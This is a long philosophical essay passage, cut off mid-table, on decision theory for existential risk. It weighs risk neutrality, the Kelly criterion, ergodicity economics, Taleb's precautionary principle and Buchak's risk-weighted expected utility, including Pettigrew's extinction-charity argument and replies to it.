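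Another argument uses an urn of 100 numbered balls. We can either save one person for certain or take a risky option that saves 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn. Bob, one of the 1,000, is no worse off if we save him on ball 2 instead, since the two balls are equally likely. We can move the others in the same way until we save ten people whichever ball is drawn. The risky option now saves ten people for certain, which is better than saving one.

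In Carlsmith's remaining argument, 1,000 people are drowning. Each has a 0.1% chance of living if we save one of them at random and a 1% chance if we take the risky option, so they would all want us to take the risk.

These are good reasons not to reject a choice merely because it will probably fail, but they are less persuasive when everyone's life is at stake. The urn argument, like the case of Ann and Bob, leaves out whether people live or die together, which matters to someone who fears the end of humanity. The chain of coin tosses assumes that doubling the number of people saved is worth an even chance of saving no one, however many lives are involved. After 33 tosses, saving one life for certain is only as good as a chance of about one in 8.6 billion of saving 8.6 billion people. Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning leads to fanaticism if utility is unbounded, and says this is partly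 why he is interested in bounded utility functions.

### Double or nothing with the world

The same chain of doublings looks much less attractive when each step stakes the whole world. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a March 2022 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

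Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes. If they were in the same universe, people from the first might eventually have settled the second planet anyway, so the copy would not double the value. Cowen told him to set that aside and asked how likely it was that anything would be left after many rounds. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

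Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.4 in a million | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

After 20 rounds, the expected value is about 49% higher than at the start, but almost certainly nothing is left. The expected value stays high only because, in the rare case of survival, there are more than a million Earths.

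For any fixed number of rounds, Bankman-Fried's answer follows from linear utility. But Cowen asked about playing without a stopping point, and a player who never stops loses everything with probability one. The expected value of never stopping is therefore zero, although the expected value of stopping after n rounds grows without limit as n increases. A risk-neutral player has no best plan, because stopping one round later always has a higher expected value. If she keeps playing for that reason, she eventually loses everything.

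The long-run argument doesn't justify her playing, because although the rounds are numerous and independent, each stakes everything won in earlier rounds, and one loss ends the series. Her reason for playing has to be that her utility is linear in the number of Earths. Someone whose utility is the square root of value needs a 71% chance of success to play even once. A player with bounded utility may accept early rounds at good enough odds, but will eventually find a further doubling not worth the risk.

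This part of the interview became notorious after FTX collapsed. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing him for fraud, said that Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, presented the remark alongside the interview. Kaplan also stressed that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money, which was not his to use. That would be wrong whatever his attitude to risk, so the case is weak evidence against risk neutrality.

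### The Kelly fraction

A gambler who can choose her stake has a better option than double or nothing. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire, each right with probability q, and bets on them at even odds. Staking all her capital every time maximises its expected value, but Kelly remarks that this would be little comfort, since she will probably be broke after many bets.

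Suppose that she instead stakes a fixed fraction f of her capital on each bet. Each win multiplies her capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting capital of V₀ has become

V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

If we take logarithms and divide by the number of bets, we get the average growth rate. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of wins approaches q, so the growth rate approaches

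g(f) = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero, that is, where q/(1 + f) = (1 − q)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = 2q − 1.

At Cowen's odds, q is 0.51, so the gambler should stake 2% of her capital. The next table shows what happens to £1 over 1,000 bets. The typical result is the median, which comes from 510 wins.

| Share staked | Expected result | Typical result |
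|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1.49 | £1.22 |
| 4% | £2.22 | £1.00 |
| 10% | £7.37 | £0.05 |
| 100% | about £400 million | £0 |

Raising the stake always raises the expected result. But raising it beyond 2% makes the typical result worse, and above about 4% the gambler typically loses money even though every bet is in her favour.

A gambler might use the Kelly fraction because she has log utility or because she wants the fastest long-run growth. The formula for g(f) is also the expected logarithm of her capital after one bet, if she starts with one unit, so someone with log utility stakes 2% even if she will bet only once. Kelly had long-run growth in mind. He wrote that his gambler uses the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets when winnings are reinvested, and that her reason has nothing to do with how much she values money. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet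 one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise expected value on every bet, because his gains add up instead of multiplying.

Neither reason shows that a person with linear utility is mistaken. Kelly proved that in an endless game the Kelly gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. But he admitted that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. After 20 rounds at 51%, someone who has staked everything each time is almost certainly behind the Kelly gambler, but in 1.4 cases in a million she has about a million times her original capital. If money is worth the same to her at every level, that small chance makes her strategy better.

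Samuelson argues in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* that someone who maximises growth is virtually certain to end up richer after a long series than someone who uses a different strategy, but that maximising growth need not be optimal for any finite series. He repeats both points in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), where he grants that a log maximiser will beat him with a probability approaching one, but still bets to suit his own taste for risk. Ross adds that insisting on maximum growth means calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational.

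Samuelson showed in 1963 that preferring whichever option will more probably leave one better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose gamble X has a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while gamble Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. X is more likely than not to beat doing nothing, and doing nothing is more likely than not to beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time. The rule is not reliably cautious either. Someone following it would accept one round of Cowen's game, which succeeds 51% of the time, but reject a commitment to two rounds, which succeeds 26% of the time.

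The Kelly fraction can't guide the launch choice, because a launch stakes the whole world and can't be scaled down to a stake of, say, 2%. At a stake of 100%, the growth rate is minus infinity unless success is certain, so a growth maximiser, like the log maximiser, accepts no risk.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists averaged over possibilities when they should have averaged over time. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average across many parallel copies of a system equals its average in a single copy over a long time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, claims that economic theory assumes these two averages are equal in cases where they aren't.

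His standard example is a coin toss that raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Across many people who each toss once, average wealth rises by 5%. But a person who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her starting wealth. Over 100 tosses, expected wealth grows about 130-fold, while someone who gets 50 heads and 50 tails is left with about 0.5% of her money. The high average comes from a few very lucky people, and she gets none of their winnings unless they agree to pool them.

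In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed assuming that people optimise the growth of their wealth over time. This means maximising expected log wealth when gains multiply and expected wealth when they add up. Peters and Adamou extend this idea in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) by treating a utility function as a description of how a person's wealth changes over time, not as part of her psychology. On this view, someone who looks averse to risk may simply be facing gambles that compound.

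Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues gave the same people gambles that added to their money and gambles that multiplied it. The participants' choices fitted roughly linear utility for the additive gambles and roughly logarithmic utility for the multiplicative ones.

Economists have disputed both the theory and the experiment. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. It applies even to a choice one person makes once, and its axioms don't require anyone to receive the average.

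They also argue that growth is a poor goal even when wealth multiplies. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with less than half a cent. In each round, process B has a 99.99% chance of multiplying her wealth by ten, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). B gives her a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the average base-ten logarithm of the growth factor is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser chooses A.

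Doctor and colleagues object that an early version of the experiment treated each gamble as if participants received its result straight away. But participants faced 312 choices in each condition, and the experimenters then picked ten at random to determine the payment and kept the total between zero and about $560. Multiplied gains are also harder to work out than added ones, and people may have become more cautious because they were less sure of the odds. Matthew Ford and John Kay conclude more mildly that maximising growth can't be a complete theory of decision on its own.

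Peters is right that an expected value may differ greatly from anything an individual is likely to experience, and anyone who reinvests her winnings should know this. It doesn't follow that she must care most about the typical result. His criterion of maximising expected growth also gives too little guidance when ruin is possible. If humanity has some chance of extinction whatever it does, every option has an expected growth rate of minus infinity, so the criterion ranks a one-in-a-billion risk the same as a 90% risk.

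### The future that ruin destroys

Those risks do differ in expected value, and a risk-neutral person can still count ruin as extremely bad. Ruin is a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible, so its harm includes losing everything that would otherwise have come later. Someone who counts only the present will greatly underestimate that harm.

Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value of 1, and that at the end of each century there is a 0.1% chance of extinction. The present century counts for 1, the next for 0.999, the one after for 0.999², and so on. The sum is

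1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1/0.001 = 1,000.

The status quo is therefore worth 1,000. A venture that would double the value of this century alone raises that to 1,001 if it succeeds. If it fails, the value is 0. The break-even risk is then

p* = (1,001 − 1,000)/(1,001 − 0) ≈ 0.1%.

Someone who ignored the later centuries would compare 2 with 1 and accept a risk of up to 50%. But if success would double the value of every century, G is worth 2,000, and the break-even risk really is 50%. All three figures come from the same risk-neutral rule. They differ because a temporary gain, unlike a permanent one, is small compared with the future that the venture puts at risk.

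How much risk a temporary gain can justify depends on how long humanity would otherwise last.

| Extinction risk per century without the venture | Value of the future | Break-even risk for doubling this century | Break-even risk for doubling every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

A pessimist about humanity's prospects should therefore take larger risks for a short-lived benefit, and so should someone who discounts the future. If she gives welfare 1% less weight for each year it lies in the future, the status quo in the 0.1% case is worth only about 1.6, and she will accept a 39% risk to double the value of the present century.

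A permanent benefit can also justify a much larger one-off risk than a recurring one, as much as 50% in the case of a doubling. Suppose instead that the doubling lasts only as long as humanity keeps using a technology that adds to the extinction risk in every century. With twice the value per century, the future is worth 2 divided by the total risk per century. This equals the break-even value of 1,000 when the total risk is 0.2%, so the technology may add only about 0.1 percentage points per century.

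Cowen's game is different again because its gains compound. If humanity played one round every century, it would last about two centuries on average. But the expected value of each century would be about 1.9% higher than the one before, so the expected value of the whole future would be infinite. So if each success doubles the future as well as the present, the risk of losing the future is no reason for a risk-neutral person to refuse the game.

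For the same reason, if the values 0, 1 and 10 already cover the whole future, we can't reduce the 90% figure because ruin is permanent. That would count the lost centuries twice. But if the 10 covers only the first few decades after a successful launch, the calculation leaves out most of what is at stake.

### The ruin-based precautionary principle

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject the risk-neutral calculation's treatment of ruin as a finite loss. Under their principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless its supporters show that it is almost certainly safe. They apply this rule only to harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it irreversibly, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other harms.

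Taleb and colleagues argue that if someone repeatedly takes a small risk of ruin, the chance that she will eventually be ruined approaches 100%. With a risk of one in 10,000, the probability of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. They add that anyone who finds one such risk reasonable must find the next one reasonable too. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

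The arithmetic is correct as long as the risks don't shrink. If the risk were 0.1% in the first century and halved in each later one, the total would never reach 0.2%. If some risk remains whatever we do, as in the example with 0.1% per century, ruin is eventually certain under every policy, so that certainty can't be a reason to prefer one policy to another. Policies would still differ in how long humanity is likely to survive and how good its life will be until then. Accepting one risk also doesn't commit anyone to accepting the next. Someone who takes a one-off 40% risk of ruin to double the value of every future century can refuse the same risk when it would double the value of only one.

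The next premise is that the harm is infinite. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is infinitely bad. Since they take benefits to be finite, any nonzero chance of such destruction outweighs every possible benefit. They are right that losing everyone is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, because the survivors of a lesser disaster can rebuild. But if humanity faces other dangers, its expected future is finite, and so is the expected loss, which was 1,000 in the example. And if the future were infinitely valuable, a venture that improved every century, or made survival more likely, could bring an infinite benefit too. The premise also conflicts with the Continuity axiom.

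Taleb and colleagues avoid the most extreme consequences of their argument by treating some risks as practically zero. They reason that ordinary natural variations can't ruin the planet, because the Earth has survived trillions of them over three billion years. A person who crosses the street risks only her own life, which is bound to end anyway, and her death doesn't spread to others. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nobody could have been around to observe a record that ended in ruin.

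The remaining premises concern what we can know. In a closely connected system one failure can set off others, so the largest event may do more damage than all the rest combined. Statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed. We can learn little about them from past data, and in the case of ruin the decisive evidence would come too late. Doubts about the models should therefore make us more careful, since greater uncertainty raises the probability of the worst outcomes. Distrust of climate models, for example, is a further reason to limit emissions.

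This part of the argument doesn't depend on infinite harm. A risk-neutral person can accept that engineers tend to underestimate p for new technologies with global reach, and raise her own estimate. She will then refuse many launches she would otherwise have accepted. But she still has to estimate p, and she can find a launch worthwhile.

Taleb and colleagues apply the principle according to whether the possible harm is local or systemic. They exempt small-scale nuclear energy because an accident would do limited damage of a well-studied kind. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread beyond control and which almost everyone eats. Their judgement about crops relies on their view that breeding by trial and error weeds out mistakes locally and genetic engineering doesn't, a claim about biology that probability theory can't settle.

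The main objection to the principle is that doing nothing can also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction per century, and a new technology would lower this to 0.1% but carries a one-off risk of 0.5%. With the technology, the chance of extinction is about 0.6% this century and 0.1% in each later century. A rule against any action that might cause ruin forbids the technology and so makes ruin more likely. Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help, because both options then have infinite expected harm. The natural way to choose between them is to compare probabilities, which is the kind of weighing the principle was meant to replace.

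Taleb and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that people may starve without modified crops. They call it deceitful, like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that bad policy causes hunger and that simpler remedies exist. They also warn that intervening to prevent a disaster often creates new systemic risks, and they compare unnecessary intervention to dangerous surgery for a benign growth. They think it is usually better to remove the cause of the danger or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading.

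This is a reasonable reply when the threat is local or when people can remove its source. Famine, for example, would not end humanity. The reply doesn't work if the existing threat is also one of ruin and people can't remove its source, as with an asteroid on course for the Earth. In that case the growth is not benign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Taleb and colleagues could still insist that the intervention is more dangerous than it looks, but they would then be disputing the size of two probabilities, and a risk-neutral person can join that dispute on the same terms.

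## Risk aversion that does not come from diminishing value

Expected utility theory attributes all caution to concave utility, which seems to leave out the ordinary wish to avoid the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. She would see 50 on average at the second reserve, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first to avoid the risk of seeing none.

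If Sheila is reasonable, someone could reasonably agree that success in the launch choice is ten times as good as the status quo and still refuse at a risk far below 90%. We can't tell from Sheila's choice alone that she is averse to risk itself, because a slightly concave utility function would explain it equally well. But some combinations of choices fit no utility function.

### The Allais choices

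The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known combination in 1953. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* gives a version that we can picture as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because L1's prize is much bigger and a 10% chance is hardly worse than an 11% chance. Most people also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them rich for certain, while L3 might leave them with nothing.

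For an expected-utility maximiser, preferring L1 to L2 means that

0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m).

Preferring L4 to L3 means exactly the reverse:

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

No utility function satisfies both inequalities, however sharply it curves. These preferences violate Independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under L1 as under L2, and the same under L3 as under L4, so by that axiom they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4.

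A review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: call the common preferences irrational, describe the outcomes differently, or give up expected utility. The usual new description counts regret as part of the outcome, which removes the contradiction. Someone who draws ticket 1 under L3 gets nothing and knows that she turned down a certain million, so her outcome is worse than the $0 in L1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can.

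The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that this strategy makes decision theory trivial. If the same result can count as two different outcomes because of any difference in what might have happened, almost any pattern of choices becomes consistent. Regret is also a poor explanation of caution in the launch choice, because extinction would leave nobody to feel it.

### Buchak's rule

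Buchak gives up expected utility theory. She argues that someone who knows the value and probability of each outcome must still decide how much risk of a worse outcome to accept for a chance of a better one. Two people who agree on the values and probabilities can decide differently, and she thinks both can be rational.

Her rule represents the answer by a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. We list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is then

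REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …,

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ that of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which she is sure to equal or exceed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², improvements count for less than their probability and the worst outcomes count for more. With that function, a 50% chance has a weight of only 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 birds to Sheila.

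The same function can explain the Allais choices, but only if money has diminishing value. If we set the utility of $0 to zero, the function produces both common preferences when $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million. Someone whose utility is the square root of money falls within this range, but someone who values every dollar equally falls outside it and chooses L3.

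In the launch choice, suppose that utility equals value and r(p) = p². The worst outcome is worth 0, and the chance of improving on it by 10 is 1 − p, which gets a weight of (1 − p)². Launching is worth 10(1 − p)², which equals the status quo's value of 1 when p is about 68%. Someone who maximises the expected square root of value has the same break-even risk. The two methods agree about any gamble between one prize and an outcome worth zero, because (1 − p)²v is the square of (1 − p)√v.

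Buchak's theory permits this caution but doesn't require it. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts expected-utility maximisers as rational. Someone who launches at a risk of 89% therefore doesn't violate her theory.

### Telling the two kinds of caution apart

The two people differ in other choices. The table gives their break-even risks in variations on the launch choice. In the last two rows, a coin toss determines whether they face the choice, and they must commit to an option before the toss.

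| Variation | Linear utility, r(p) = p² | Square-root utility, r(p) = p |
|---|---|---|
| Original launch choice | 68% | 68% |
| 100 units of value exist elsewhere whatever happens | 68% | 90% |
| A loss of 0.01 or a gain of 0.09 | 68% | 90% |
| If the coin lands tails, the world stays at S | 54% | 68% |
| If the coin lands tails, the world gets G | 86% | 68% |

The second and third rows show the effects of linear utility. A fixed amount of value in distant galaxies doesn't affect the risk-weighted person's choices, and she is as cautious about small stakes as about large ones. She won't risk £1 on a coin toss unless she could win more than £3. Rabin's theorem also doesn't apply to her. She refuses to risk $100 for $110 at every level of wealth, but she will risk $1,000 for $3,100.

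The last two rows test Independence. The outcome on tails makes no difference to the square-root maximiser, but it matters to the risk-weighted person because it changes the overall gamble. If tails leaves the world at S, staying at S on heads gives her complete certainty, and she demands a lot to give that up. If tails brings G, she faces an uncertain future whatever she does, so she has less safety to lose by launching.

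### Choices that come one after another

Because she evaluates a gamble as a whole, her preference can change partway through it. Suppose a coin toss gives her G on tails and, on heads, a choice between S and a launch with an 80% risk of catastrophe. Before the toss, planning to launch on heads is worth 3.6 to her, and planning to choose S is worth 3.25. After heads, she prefers S, because launching is now worth only 0.4 and S is worth 1.

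A trader can exploit this. Before the toss, the decision-maker gives up 0.1 units of value to exchange the plan of staying at S for a commitment to launch. If the coin lands heads, she gives up another 0.1 to be released. She ends up with S minus 0.2 on heads or G minus 0.1 on tails, and would have done better either way by refusing to trade.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of rules like Buchak's can generally argue either that the rule doesn't lead to the alleged failure or that the failure is acceptable. If the risk-weighted person foresees that she will want to be released, she can refuse the first trade. She then loses nothing to the trader, but has to settle for a plan that she ranks second. She would even pay 0.1 to someone who could force her to launch, although carrying out the plan herself would cost nothing. Alternatively, she can stick to her original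 plan after heads. This fits Buchak's view that the risk function describes how a person pursues her aims as a whole, since a launch can be worth more as part of one overall gamble than alone. But it also means taking an 80% risk that she would reject if she considered only what is still possible.

The same feature can make her refuse free information. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60%, so that launching is worth 1.6 to her. A free safety test would revise the risk to either 50% or 70%, with equal probability, and she knows she would launch at 50% and cancel at 70%. With the test, she faces a 25% chance of C, a 50% chance of S and a 25% chance of G, which is worth only 1.125 to her. She would therefore rather launch without testing, although the square-root maximiser would want the test.

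Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, report Buchak's defence of refusing free information, which is that the information might be misleading. Here the test has a 15% chance of leading her to cancel a launch that would have succeeded. That is a real drawback, but the test also has a 35% chance of stopping a launch that would have ended in catastrophe. A rule meant to express caution therefore recommends skipping a safety test, and this objection is stronger in public decisions than in birdwatching.

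### When survival is the risky option

In the launch choice, catastrophe is the worst outcome, so risk aversion favours the status quo. This changes if the status quo might lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose S is a gamble with a 10% chance of lasting misery, worth −10, and a 90% chance of a future worth 2.22. Its expected value is still 1, and a risk-neutral person's break-even risk is still 90%. But with r(p) = p², S is worth −0.1, less than extinction's value of 0. The cautious person would now launch at any risk, even if extinction were certain.

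Pettigrew uses this possibility to argue against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. The usual argument for longtermism is that such efforts have the highest expected value. Pettigrew grants that the value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering, but denies that we must maximise expected value.

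His model has four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives the weight of each future for someone with r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
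| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund, or give to a Quiet End Foundation. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which aims to end humanity painlessly, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, giving to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation, while saving 100 young children for certain would add only about 7,000 less happy years. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation reduces expected value by about as much as giving to the Happy Future Fund increases it.

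Risk weighting reverses the order. The happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, but because it is the best outcome and very unlikely, it receives only about a fifth of the miserable future's weight. The possible misery of survival therefore outweighs the possible happiness. By this measure, the Quiet End Foundation gains about nine million units and the Happy Future Fund loses about as many.

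The donor in this example isn't unusually timid. She would exchange a 50% chance of seeing 100 birds for the certainty of seeing 36, and in the original launch choice she would accept a risk of up to 78%. She supports extinction because she gives so much weight to the worst case, and in Pettigrew's model extinction isn't the worst case. Concave utility can have the same effect if there is a limit to how good outcomes can be but no limit to how bad misery can be, so the problem isn't confined to Buchak's theory.

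### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same whatever the probability of extinction, as long as the exponent in r is at least 1.5. Other changes can reverse it. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold increase wouldn't be enough. Pettigrew also considers a case where both charities spend some of their money on making better futures more likely if humanity survives. The Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the other at an exponent of 1.5, but not at 2.

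The probability of the miserable future matters most. With an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses if that probability is below about one in 24 million instead of one in ten million. Raising the exponent to 2 lowers the threshold to about one in 100 million, but raising it to 10 hardly lowers it further, because even a very cautious donor then cares more about losing the 99% chance of a mediocre future. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, so the argument can establish only that a moderately cautious person might have to favour extinction.

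One could instead treat the conclusion as evidence against the theory. Buchak's rule is attractive largely because it captures choices that ordinary cautious people make. Most of those people would surely refuse to end humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one is 100 times as likely. But expected value also conflicts with intuition when the stakes are this large. In Pettigrew's model, it implies that adding one in ten billion to the probability of the happy future is better than saving a million children. Pettigrew says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

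### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew has a second argument, meant to apply even to donors who are not risk averse. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous slope. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured, and she has no time to consult the others. All eight agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome would be. Five would go on, but three are more averse to risk and would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that when we might harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

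Buchak proposed a stricter principle, that when we choose for one person and don't know her attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since it would forbid a risk even if the chance that she would object were one in a million. He also notes that governments may build nuclear power stations although some reasonable people find the danger unacceptable. His own version combines the attitudes of everyone who might be affected and gives the cautious ones extra weight. Since most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, he concludes that even a bold donor might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

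This step is weaker than it looks. Pettigrew leaves open how to combine people's attitudes, but suggests a weighted average of their risk functions. In his model, a risk-neutral person loses over 100 times as much from the Quiet End Foundation as a person with an exponent of 1.5 gains from it. If everyone else has that exponent, the group favours the Happy Future Fund when risk-neutral people have 1% of the total weight. If everyone else has an exponent of 2, risk-neutral people need about 2%. The group would therefore favour the Quiet End Foundation only if the cautious majority had almost all the weight, which is close to the principle that Pettigrew rejects.

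Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If a person's attitude is only a judgement about how to pursue their goals, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for anyone else to adopt it, except perhaps a legal proxy or an elected representative. If it reflects what is good for the person, it leads to a conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob both have Allais-like preferences, and a government can choose between two policies.

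| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob prefers it because a 1% chance of the large benefit appeals to him more than a 2% chance of the small one. (With linear utility and r(p) = p², both preferences follow if the large benefit is ten times as good as the small one.) In every column, the two policies give the same benefits to the same number of people and differ at most in who gets which benefit. An impartial government should therefore find the policies equally good, even though both people prefer the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most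 promising answer is to deny that such preferences reflect what is good for Ann and Bob. Someone could instead reject their account of impartiality, or reject the premise that what is better for everyone is better overall, which Harsanyi's theorem also uses.

They explain the hiking case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has consented, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

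Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The later child, a different person, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. She should wait by the earlier child's standards and take the gamble by the later child's, so whichever child she has, she will have chosen wrongly by that child's standards. Mogensen also argues, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, that respect for other people's attitudes doesn't require us to avoid risk when we choose for future generations.

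### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

Even a very cautious donor has more than Pettigrew's three options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a middling or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction. They add that people are very unlikely to give up having children voluntarily. Real attempts to bring about extinction would therefore involve violence and might fail, leaving the survivors in a worse world and making lasting misery more likely. These replies remove most of the practical importance of Pettigrew's ranking of the three options, though they don't refute it.

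Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that risk weighting can undermine a natural reason for a pessimist to wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on our planet and another both become dystopias, and a 70% chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a donor with this attitude to risk would prefer the planet to be empty. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is a 50% chance that it will first be able to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. The donor regards that as an improvement, so waiting ought to appeal to her. But under the rule, ending humanity now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting adds a middle outcome, two empty planets, which lowers the weight of utopia from 49% to about 12% but the weight of dystopia only from 51% to about 28%.

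### What the caution is about

A cautious donor who compares causes must also decide whether her caution applies to the state of the world or to her own contribution. Suppose eight billion people face a 1% risk of extinction. A gift to a health charity would certainly save ten lives. A gift to a project on extinction risk would have three chances in 100 million of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, and two chances in 100 million of causing one that otherwise wouldn't. The table gives the value of each gift in lives.

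| Attitude to risk | Health charity | Extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 10 | 80 |
| r(p) = p², applied to the state of the world | about 10 | 158 |
| r(p) = p², applied to the difference she makes | 10 | −320 |

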